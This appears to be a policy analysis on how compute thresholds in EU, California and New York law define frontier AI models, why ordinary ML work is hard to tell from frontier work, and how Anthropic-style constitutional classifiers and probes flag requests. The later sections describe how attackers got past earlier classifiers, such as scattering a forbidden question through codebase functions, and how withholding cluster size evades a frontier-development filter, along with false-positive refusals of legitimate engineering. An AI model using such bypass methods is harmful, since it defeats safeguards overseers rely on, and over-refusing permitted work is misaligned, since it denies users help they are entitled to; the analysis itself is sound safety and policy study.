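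A run with a small compute total can also be part of LLM development. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes tasks that train a model with Qwen3-0.6B's design on 1 billion tokens. By the same formula, that takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, the same as the embedder example, but the aim is to find better ways of training LLMs, so compute alone doesn't distinguish the two. Whether such small experiments help with large models is a separate question.

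### Embedders that start with pretraining

A few search models are pretrained from scratch rather than built on an existing model. For *Conan-Embedding-v2*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained their own 1.4-billion-parameter LLM because they thought existing backbones were poorly suited to embedding. An ordinary LLM processes each token using only the ones before it, whereas an embedder can use the whole text at once. The team built a tokenizer, pretrained the model on about 3 trillion tokens with extra news and question-answer text, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. They then began contrastive training, gradually letting the model use later tokens as well.

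The pretraining alone took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/4,000 of 10^26 but 7,000 times as much as the 1-billion-token tuning run. Tencent's embedder averaged 73.5 on English tasks in May 2025, just ahead of Gemini's 73.3. Developers can also reach scores like this by starting from an existing LLM. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter embedder did so and scored 74.6 in June on an English benchmark where Gemini also scored 73.3, although it was almost three times as large as Tencent's.

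Rerankers have similar exceptions. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) describes two versions that do the same job. One starts from a mixture-of-experts foundation model that its developers built themselves, and the other starts from an Alibaba embedder. When a project builds its own foundation model, "pretraining pipeline" accurately describes much of the engineering, even though the product is a search component.

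## Where do laws put the frontier line?

Unlike Anthropic, legislators have set numerical thresholds. The European Union, California and New York all define the models they regulate partly by training compute, with thresholds between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, and all three also require some generality. An ordinary embedding model falls outside each definition, though in Europe its training compute alone might not exclude it.

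### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a much larger group than frontier models. The Act describes them as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That description is hard for a developer to apply, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

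An earlier working paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The change matters for companies that pretrain small LLMs. For example, the LLM that Tencent built as the base for its Conan embedder took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft threshold but below the final one.

The test is only indicative, so a model can pass it and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The news site PYMNTS reported that a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP and although its output is text.

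The EU AI Act sets a second threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", as AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* notes in a comparison of frontier laws. The EU Act presumes that a model above this threshold is capable enough to pose such risks, and the developer has to assess and reduce them. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

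Developers who modify someone else's general-purpose model can become providers of a new one only if they change it significantly. The European Commission decides this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit, and a company that exceeds it has duties only for the modification.

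### California and New York

California's threshold is a thousand times higher than the EU's first one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, have general output and be adaptable to many different tasks.

The law then divides developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model has to publish a short transparency report when releasing it and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it counts as a "large" frontier developer and also has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A laboratory funded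 by investors rather than revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and have only the lighter duties.

Senate Bill 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute. But a person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On the natural reading, a startup that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not be a frontier developer, though the result might still be a frontier model.

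An earlier California bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have set a separate threshold for modified models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of 10^26, close to the EU's one-third. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

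New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will use almost the same definitions as California's law from 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute threshold, rule for counting later training and revenue test. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law.

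### The federal proposals

Congress has not settled on a definition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Sponsors mostly describe what these bills cover in words rather than numbers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents the SAFE AI Act as requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" and "frontier labs" but gives no compute figure. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, varied its duties by developer size and focused on "the largest developers and most advanced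 models", according to its sponsor in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

A federal definition could change where California draws the frontier line. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in Senate Bill 53. Its recommendations must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

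### Three models under these laws

A startup might tune Qwen3-0.6B into an embedder using 1 billion tokens. Pretraining Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts the embedder's total compute above the EU's first threshold. But the embedder doesn't meet the other half of the Commission's test, because it returns lists of numbers and can't generate language, images or video. The startup's own training would take about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and it would need 12,000 such runs to reach a third of the pretraining total.

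A yes-or-no reranker built on the same backbone is a less clear case under the output test, because it keeps the part of the network that predicts words. Like the transcription model, it should still fall outside the definition because it does one narrow job. The one-third rule protects its developer too.

In the second case, a startup takes a 7-billion-parameter LLM that another company pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it on 100 billion more. The original run took about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the LLM counts as general-purpose in the EU. The startup adds 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.7% of the original compute. The startup would be presumed to be the provider of a new model only after training on about 5 trillion tokens, which would take around two years on eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

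The third is a new LLM trained from scratch with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold.

| Test | Embedder | 7-billion-parameter LLM | New frontier LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, with backbone | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| EU: general-purpose model? | No, because it generates no language or images | Yes, but the startup isn't the provider of a new model | Yes |
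| EU: systemic risk? | No | Not presumed | Presumed |
| California and New York: frontier model? | No | No | Yes |
| California and New York: large frontier developer? | No | No | Only with revenue above $500 million |

Under the one-third rule, a company that spends 10^23 FLOP on further training is presumed to have made a new model if the original took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but not if the original took 10^24. Yet the model built on the larger original may well be more capable. A company's share of the training compute is a sensible basis for assigning paperwork but a poor measure of danger.

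### Why legislators chose compute

Senate Bill 53 lists what the Department of Technology must consider when it recommends a new definition. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. These criteria explain much of the appeal of a compute threshold.

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts by multiplying the planned number of parameters by the planned number of training tokens, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is over. Compute is harder to verify from outside, because the total can't be read from the finished model, but the number of chips and the length of the run give a fair estimate.

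A high threshold also spares small companies. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would need three months to perform 10^26 FLOP, so no startup will reach the threshold by accident. A California Legislature bill analysis includes a statement that the companies covered "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. Legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

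### What a compute threshold misses

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need only 10^25 in just over two years. Its developer would then have no duties under California's law, even if the model were dangerous. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. They let more companies pass 10^26, so the law could cover companies that are no longer at the frontier.

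California's legislators wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. The annual review is meant to keep the definition current, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. The EU can move faster because the Act lets the Commission amend the systemic-risk threshold without a new law.

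Distillation is a harder problem, because a larger "teacher" model does much of the computation behind the new model. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLM on 1 trillion tokens written by a teacher takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the EU's first threshold of 10^23. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating the text takes another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, include synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute, so the total passes 10^23. That total is still far below 10^25 and leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

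The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The smaller model had to have similar capabilities to the larger one, so an embedder trained on an LLM's relevance scores would not have been covered. Neither would the LLM in the example, which would cost about $600,000, including the teacher model's compute, assuming $2 an hour for each H100. The amended act has no distillation clause.

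Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and about a thousand times as much if it first reasons for a million tokens. The longer reasoning may solve problems that the short answer can't, but the training compute is the same in both cases. This omission matters more now that developers rely more on extra computation when models are used.

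Models learn to use long reasoning through reinforcement learning, which California and New York explicitly count, and this partly answers the objection. The better answer is that these laws don't treat compute as a complete measure of danger. California requires large frontier developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how they assess their models against them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also asks signatories to define tiers of systemic risk by capability. Many companies already did something similar voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it examined.

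Compute therefore determines which developers have to check for danger, and they then test their models to find it. This is reasonable as long as dangerous models also take a lot of compute to train. California's law doesn't require anyone to test a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. It encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents with their smaller models, but this doesn't extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

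### Duties on builders and limits on help

These laws place duties on a model's developer, who knows how large the model is and how much data it is training on, and regulators can ask for records afterwards. A frontier-development safeguard applies to requests for help, often before any model exists. The laws' thresholds are hard to use for such requests because an engineer who asks for distributed-training code may not have decided how much compute to use.

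Mistakes also have different consequences. A company that wrongly concludes it is a frontier developer publishes an unnecessary report, while an engineer whose request is wrongly flagged immediately loses the stronger model's help.

California's and New York's laws neither require developers to withhold help with building AI nor forbid them from withholding it. Their closest connection to Anthropic's safeguard is a disclosure rule, which requires a frontier developer's transparency report to include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. A system card can serve as that report. A limit on help with frontier development arguably counts as such a restriction, although the laws don't mention such limits.

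The SAFE AI Act would come closer to regulating development itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But these limits would apply to the company building the model, and government evaluators working inside that company could check what it was building.

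## Why is it hard to tell ordinary machine-learning work from work that advances the frontier?

A classifier that checks requests for help usually receives only a question and some code, and a student, a search team and a frontier laboratory may all send the same ones. A government evaluator inside a laboratory could inspect its chips, budget and plans. The test is whether the result would help someone build a frontier model. Even a complete and honest copy of the code may not show this, because engineers use the same tools for models of every size and results from small models often carry over to large ones.

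### The same code trains small and large models

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six LLMs that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained with one framework, xLLM. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a phone. The largest has 375 billion, of which it uses about 24 billion for each token.

xLLM divides a model's weights and gradients among the processors, as the Persian embedder project did on eight chips. For the largest model, it also splits individual grids of weights across the eight processors in each server. A single number in the configuration controls this second split: 1 for the three smallest models, 2 for the next two and 8 for the largest. The largest model's training run also used FlashAttention, the fast attention kernel that search teams use. The K2 Team has published the framework, so a university group with a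 small model may send Claude the same files as a company that is planning a very large run.

### How results from small models carry over to large ones

Shared code matters more because lessons from small models also apply to large ones. Frontier developers depend on those lessons, since even a rich laboratory can't afford to try many options at full size.

They rely partly on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls as training compute grows. To find one, a developer trains a series of small models, plots loss against compute and fits a curve. The simplest form, which ignores the floor below which loss can't fall, is

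L = a × C^(−α),

where C is compute and a and α are constants. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates of α as low as 0.05 for language models. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Conversely, a change in method that lowers the loss by 2% is worth about 40% more compute. An improvement that no user would notice in a small model could therefore save tens of millions of dollars in a frontier run, if it still works at that size.

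Training settings found on small models also help developers train large ones. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update moves the weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes computation if it is too low. Trying many rates on a large model soon takes too much computation, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains, so developers search on a small model and calculate the large model's rate from the result.

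The K2 Team did this for its six models. In experiments at small sizes, the best learning rate η fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters N:

η ∝ 1/√N.

The smallest model has 0.88 billion parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors, and its learning rate was 8 × 10^(−4). The largest uses 23.6 billion for each token, or 26.8 times as many. For that model, the rule gives a learning rate of 8 × 10^(−4) / √26.8, or about 1.5 × 10^(−4), and the team used 1.4 × 10^(−4).

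Small experiments also changed the plan for the largest model. The team first intended to use a batch of 67 million tokens for each weight update, and tested scaled-down versions of that plan on much smaller models. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, although the loss on held-out text changed by about 1% at most. The team then halved the batch for the real run.

The small runs can use very little compute. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple tuned the training settings for a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens. They then used formulas to rescale those settings for a run with about 600 times as much compute, without further tuning. Each small run took about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a seventh of what it takes to tune a small embedder on 1 billion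 tokens, though the search needed many such runs. The team chose separate settings for each kind of component in the network. This helped less at the large size, where training with one set for the whole model took 1.32 times as long to reach the same result, compared with 2.3 times as long at the small size.

Data choices can also transfer from small models to large ones. *αTransfer* (2026) gives the example of DoReMi, which used a 280-million-parameter model to choose the pretraining data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter one.

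These methods have limits. According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), learning rates transfer mainly in the early stages of training, and longer runs also need adjustments to weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In *No Second Run* (2026), a newly formed team from SII and Xinxu AI describes training a 30-billion-parameter LLM on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team argues that smaller models are reliable substitutes only if nothing but size changes. When architecture, data and infrastructure affect one another, it says, a conclusive small-scale study would cost as much as the full run. The team therefore used its two pilot runs to find faults rather than to predict scores.

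### Which improvements survive at large scale

A new training method may also work well on a small model and fail on a large one. Researchers have studied this most closely for optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the standard choice. The best trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast. Many of the larger speed-ups reported in earlier papers came from comparing against a badly tuned AdamW, which could train up to twice as fast with a better learning rate.

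Qiu and colleagues got a different result. Three newer optimisers, including Muon, kept an advantage of nearly 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly, but quickly lost it when the scaling was wrong. So when a small-scale improvement seems to fail in a larger model, the settings may be the cause, and knowing how to adjust them is valuable to a frontier developer.

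The Muon optimiser came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues benchmarked it on a model with 124 million parameters in *Muon* (2024), and Moonshot later used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. By contrast, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that optimisers that use only the sign of each gradient could beat AdamW on small models with large batches but lost that advantage at 720 million parameters.

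*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines a decade of improvements. The researchers removed newer features from a small transformer, such as its way of encoding word positions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested features together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. These modest gains were about the same at every model size tested, so they probably carry over to larger models.

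The largest efficiency gains grew with scale. An LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. By extrapolation, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. None of their models had more than 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers an enormous range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past progress may also have favoured large runs because developers kept getting more compute and looked for methods that could use it. With a fixed supply of compute, they might find more improvements that suit small runs.

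If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a student's experiment does little to advance the frontier until someone with a large cluster adopts the result. Small experiments also can't show which ideas will matter most, because a very important idea may look ordinary, or even seem to hurt performance, at small scale. If the researcher doesn't yet know whether an idea will matter, no classifier could tell from the request.

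Better data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than better model designs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from September 2026, Patel and Han trained small LLMs on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP per run, about three times the compute for the 1-billion-token embedder, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from data quality. Search engineers filter and deduplicate text too, so some of the most valuable pretraining work may look routine. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They think better model designs helped mainly by making very large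 training runs possible.

### What a single request leaves out

Even if everyone agreed which projects count as frontier work, a request might not show which project it belongs to. While the K2 Team was training its largest model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers restarted from the last saved copy, but the loss jumped again at almost the same place, and they got past the problem only by restarting from an earlier copy. During pretraining, the team went back to an earlier copy 40 times with its largest model and 43 times with its 7-billion-parameter model, so someone who asked Claude about such a jump would not reveal the model's size.

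The hardware in a request can also be misleading, because engineers test large systems on small clusters. For *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta used 256 GPUs to test whether their method of recovering from hardware failures would harm the finished model, then extrapolated from the results. A request from that stage would mention only four times as many processors as Tencent used for its rerankers.

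A coding agent sees more than a chat assistant does. An agent working in a company's repository may read a configuration file that lists parameters, tokens and servers, which is enough to estimate the training compute. But the file may describe only a test run, and the agent may be one of several that each handle part of the job. The user's employer is harder to identify, because the code rarely names it and someone trying to evade the limit is unlikely to reveal it.

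### Safety research uses the same methods

Knowing the purpose of the work would resolve many of these cases, but safety researchers often use frontier methods for a different purpose. For example, a team that wants an LLM to learn little about biological weapons might train a classifier to find documents on the subject, then remove them from the pretraining data. It would then pretrain one model on the filtered data and another on the original data, and compare the two. A developer who wants a model to score higher in mathematics could run the same experiment with a different filter. Both need a pretraining pipeline, which is the first example of restricted work in Anthropic's system card.

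Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, needs less training but still takes serious engineering. Researchers record the numbers inside an LLM as it processes text and look for patterns that correspond to concepts. If one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, a billion tokens yield about 8.2 terabytes. Researchers often train a second network to separate the concepts in this data, and may have to split the training across several processors.

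A safety researcher might look inside a network for signs of deception, but similar measurements can also help a developer make it more capable. *No Second Run* describes pilot runs in which AI agents monitored such measurements. In the second pilot, the overall figure for how evenly the model shared work among its specialised blocks looked normal, but two layers were badly unbalanced. Fixes for this and other faults, along with changes to the data and training recipe, raised the average score on 22 benchmarks from 47.8 in the first pilot to 56.8 in the main run, each after 1 trillion tokens.

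If Anthropic exempted safety research based on a user's stated purpose, anyone could claim the exemption by adding a sentence to the prompt. But without an exemption, Anthropic would withhold its best model from people working on the dangers that justify the restriction.

### The case for a narrow rule

Training at the largest scale involves problems that ordinary teams never have. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, the first failure should come after about 26 minutes. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

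Training on 100,000 GPUs takes engineering that nobody needs to tune a reranker on eight chips. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. If all the GPUs have to stop for 10 minutes each time, only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, go into training. Meta's system restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others carry on, which raises the share to 80%. The usual communication software couldn't drop failed GPUs or readmit repaired ones during a run, so the engineers had to write their own. The cluster also spans several buildings, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so the engineers keep each group inside one building.

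The data work is distinctive too. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. *No Second Run* describes building six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages in total. Designing a custom accelerator is rarer still, because few organisations could pay for it.

A restriction on work of this kind would almost never affect a search engineer, and it would apply where the largest gains appear, based on Gundlach and colleagues' evidence. It is therefore a better option than one would expect from the overlap in tools. It would allow small experiments and general-purpose kernels that a frontier laboratory could use later, but the laboratory would still have to do the large-scale engineering without Claude's best help.

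The difficulty is deciding where large scale begins. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes serious trouble training a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of just 60 servers. Training speed fell by 22% when the developers expanded from 16 servers to 60, and the data loader once took more than eight hours to start. *No Second Run* describes its project as frontier pretraining, but its model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so the run took only about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/470 of 10^26.

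### Eight cases, from ordinary to frontier

If someone knew all the facts, the projects below would run from clearly ordinary to clearly frontier work.

**Tuning a reranker** is clearly ordinary. The result sorts documents, and even Tencent's largest reranker took at most 1/46,000 of 10^26 FLOP to tune.

Tuning CLIP for a travel app is just as ordinary, although building CLIP was frontier research in 2021. The methods have hardly changed since then, but frontier research has moved on to more advanced models.

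Training an embedding model on 64 GPUs is ordinary too, even though it involves distributed training. If the GPUs are H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, a week of training uses about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/6,500 of 10^26.

**An interpretability study** is mostly ordinary. It doesn't produce a stronger model, though another developer might use its findings to build one.

**Further pretraining of a national-language LLM** by a small laboratory is also mostly ordinary work. Training an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 200 billion more tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The laboratory needs a real pretraining pipeline and ends up with a general-purpose model, but it is mainly extending the model's existing abilities to another language.

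**Training a 1-billion-parameter LLM from scratch for a paper** falls in between. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) trained a 1.39-billion-parameter model on 5.84 billion tokens, which took about 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP, or one two-millionth of 10^26. A model this small is far from the frontier, but the method a paper tests on it may also improve frontier models. In *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026), a new version of the Muon optimizer lowered the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter LLM from 2.786 to 2.782 in a single comparison on eight GPUs. With α at 0.05, that 0.14% reduction would match the effect of about 3% more compute if it held at larger sizes.

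**Writing a faster attention kernel** is mostly frontier work, because the benefit grows with the size of the training run. If the kernel cut training time by 5% and a GPU cost $2 an hour, it would save about $2.2 million in a three-month run on 10,000 GPUs, but only about $1,100 in the week of embedder training.

A pretraining run on 10,000 accelerators is clearly frontier work, because few organisations can afford one and the resulting model is usually general-purpose.

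The table applies the four rules to each case. The compute rule restricts training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and doesn't count the compute used to train the backbone. The model-type rule restricts work on models that write open-ended text, the purpose rule restricts work meant to improve frontier LLMs, and the identity rule restricts anyone employed by a frontier laboratory. "Yes" means the rule sorts the case correctly.

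| Case | Grade | Compute | Model type | Purpose | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Clearly ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if a frontier laboratory does it |
| CLIP for a travel app | Clearly ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedder on 64 GPUs | Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if a frontier laboratory does it |
| Interpretability study | Mostly ordinary | Yes | No; the model under study writes text | Yes | Not if a frontier laboratory does it |
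| National-language LLM | Mostly ordinary | Yes | No; the model writes text | Yes | Yes |
| 1-billion-parameter LLM for a paper | In between | No; the method may matter more than the run | No; any small LLM would count | Partly; depends on the paper's aim | No; a laboratory can use published results |
| Faster attention kernel | Mostly frontier | No; there may be no training run | No; there is no finished model | Partly; one kernel serves many purposes | Partly; misses work done elsewhere |
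| Run on 10,000 accelerators | Clearly frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the developer is new |

What the compute rule covers depends on its threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed for three months perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 like California's would miss the clearest frontier case in the table. A lower threshold still would not cover the kernel or the paper, because their frontier benefit comes from later runs by other people.

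Classifying requests by the user's purpose gets the most cases right, but only because the table assumes that users describe their purpose honestly. Identity is easier to check, but a rule based on it would restrict a search engineer at Google and miss a new company with enough money for 10,000 accelerators.

Anthropic's published examples name parts of the training process, so they don't follow any of the four lines. Read literally, "distributed training infrastructure" covers the 64-GPU embedder, and "pretraining pipelines" covers the national-language LLM and the model for the paper. Anyone who knows what the three search projects are can easily classify them correctly by compute, model type or purpose. Someone like Ready is therefore most at risk of being misclassified when a request shows the training code but doesn't mention the travel app.

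## How does a classifier apply the line, and how often will it be wrong?

A safety classifier has to sort requests like Ready's from the text alone, without slowing the answer much. Anthropic hasn't published how it built the classifier for frontier LLM development. It has published two papers on its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it describes Fable's biology classifier in similar terms. The frontier development classifier probably works much the same way, but its error rates could be very different.

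### From a written rule to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained from a set of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules class explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. An LLM without the usual safety training wrote requests and answers for both the harmless and harmful categories. Other software then translated, reworded and disguised them in ways that attackers use. The team fine-tuned Claude models on these labelled examples, along with ordinary harmless text, to score how likely new text is to be harmful. One classifier scores the request. Another scores the answer token by token, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

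The list of harmless content matters because it gives the classifier examples from both sides of the line. A constitution for frontier development might list "building a pretraining pipeline" as restricted and "fine-tuning an embedder for an app's own search" as harmless. Without the embedder example, the classifier would have to score embedder code by its resemblance to other examples, including pretraining code.

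The researchers also chose how many mistakes to accept. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the system to refuse up to 5% of single questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

An early prototype covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and improved the training data. These changes cut the false-positive rate to about 1.74%. With a constitution that covered only chemical weapons, the same method raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. This version stopped 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

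The constitution with the narrower subject produced fewer mistakes, so the frontier-development classifier may also make fewer, since Anthropic describes its category as narrow. But false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. Likewise, an engineer who trains models will probably get more false flags from the frontier-development classifier than the average customer does.

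### A cheap screen and a stronger check

Attackers found ways around the first system, such as scattering the words of a forbidden question through the functions of a codebase and asking the model to put them together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

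A first check called a linear probe was added to reduce the computation needed. As Claude processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. On a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters. The system averages the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

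If the probe's score is high, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The probe can be oversensitive because its flags only lead to this second check. When the team ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with the earlier designs.

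| Design | Added cost, relative to the first design | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

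According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, and its refusal rate on harmless queries is 87% lower than the original system's. That comparison uses the 0.38% refusal rate from the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the newer team's own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of harmless queries.

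These results all concern weapons, and they may not carry over to model training. Few people ask about nerve agents at work, but a machine-learning engineer may ask about training code all day. Evasion is also easier in model training. A rival laboratory with a bug in its distributed-training code can often leave out the size of its cluster and get an equally good answer, whereas two ways of disguising questions to get past the older weapons classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

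### Harmless requests blocked on purpose

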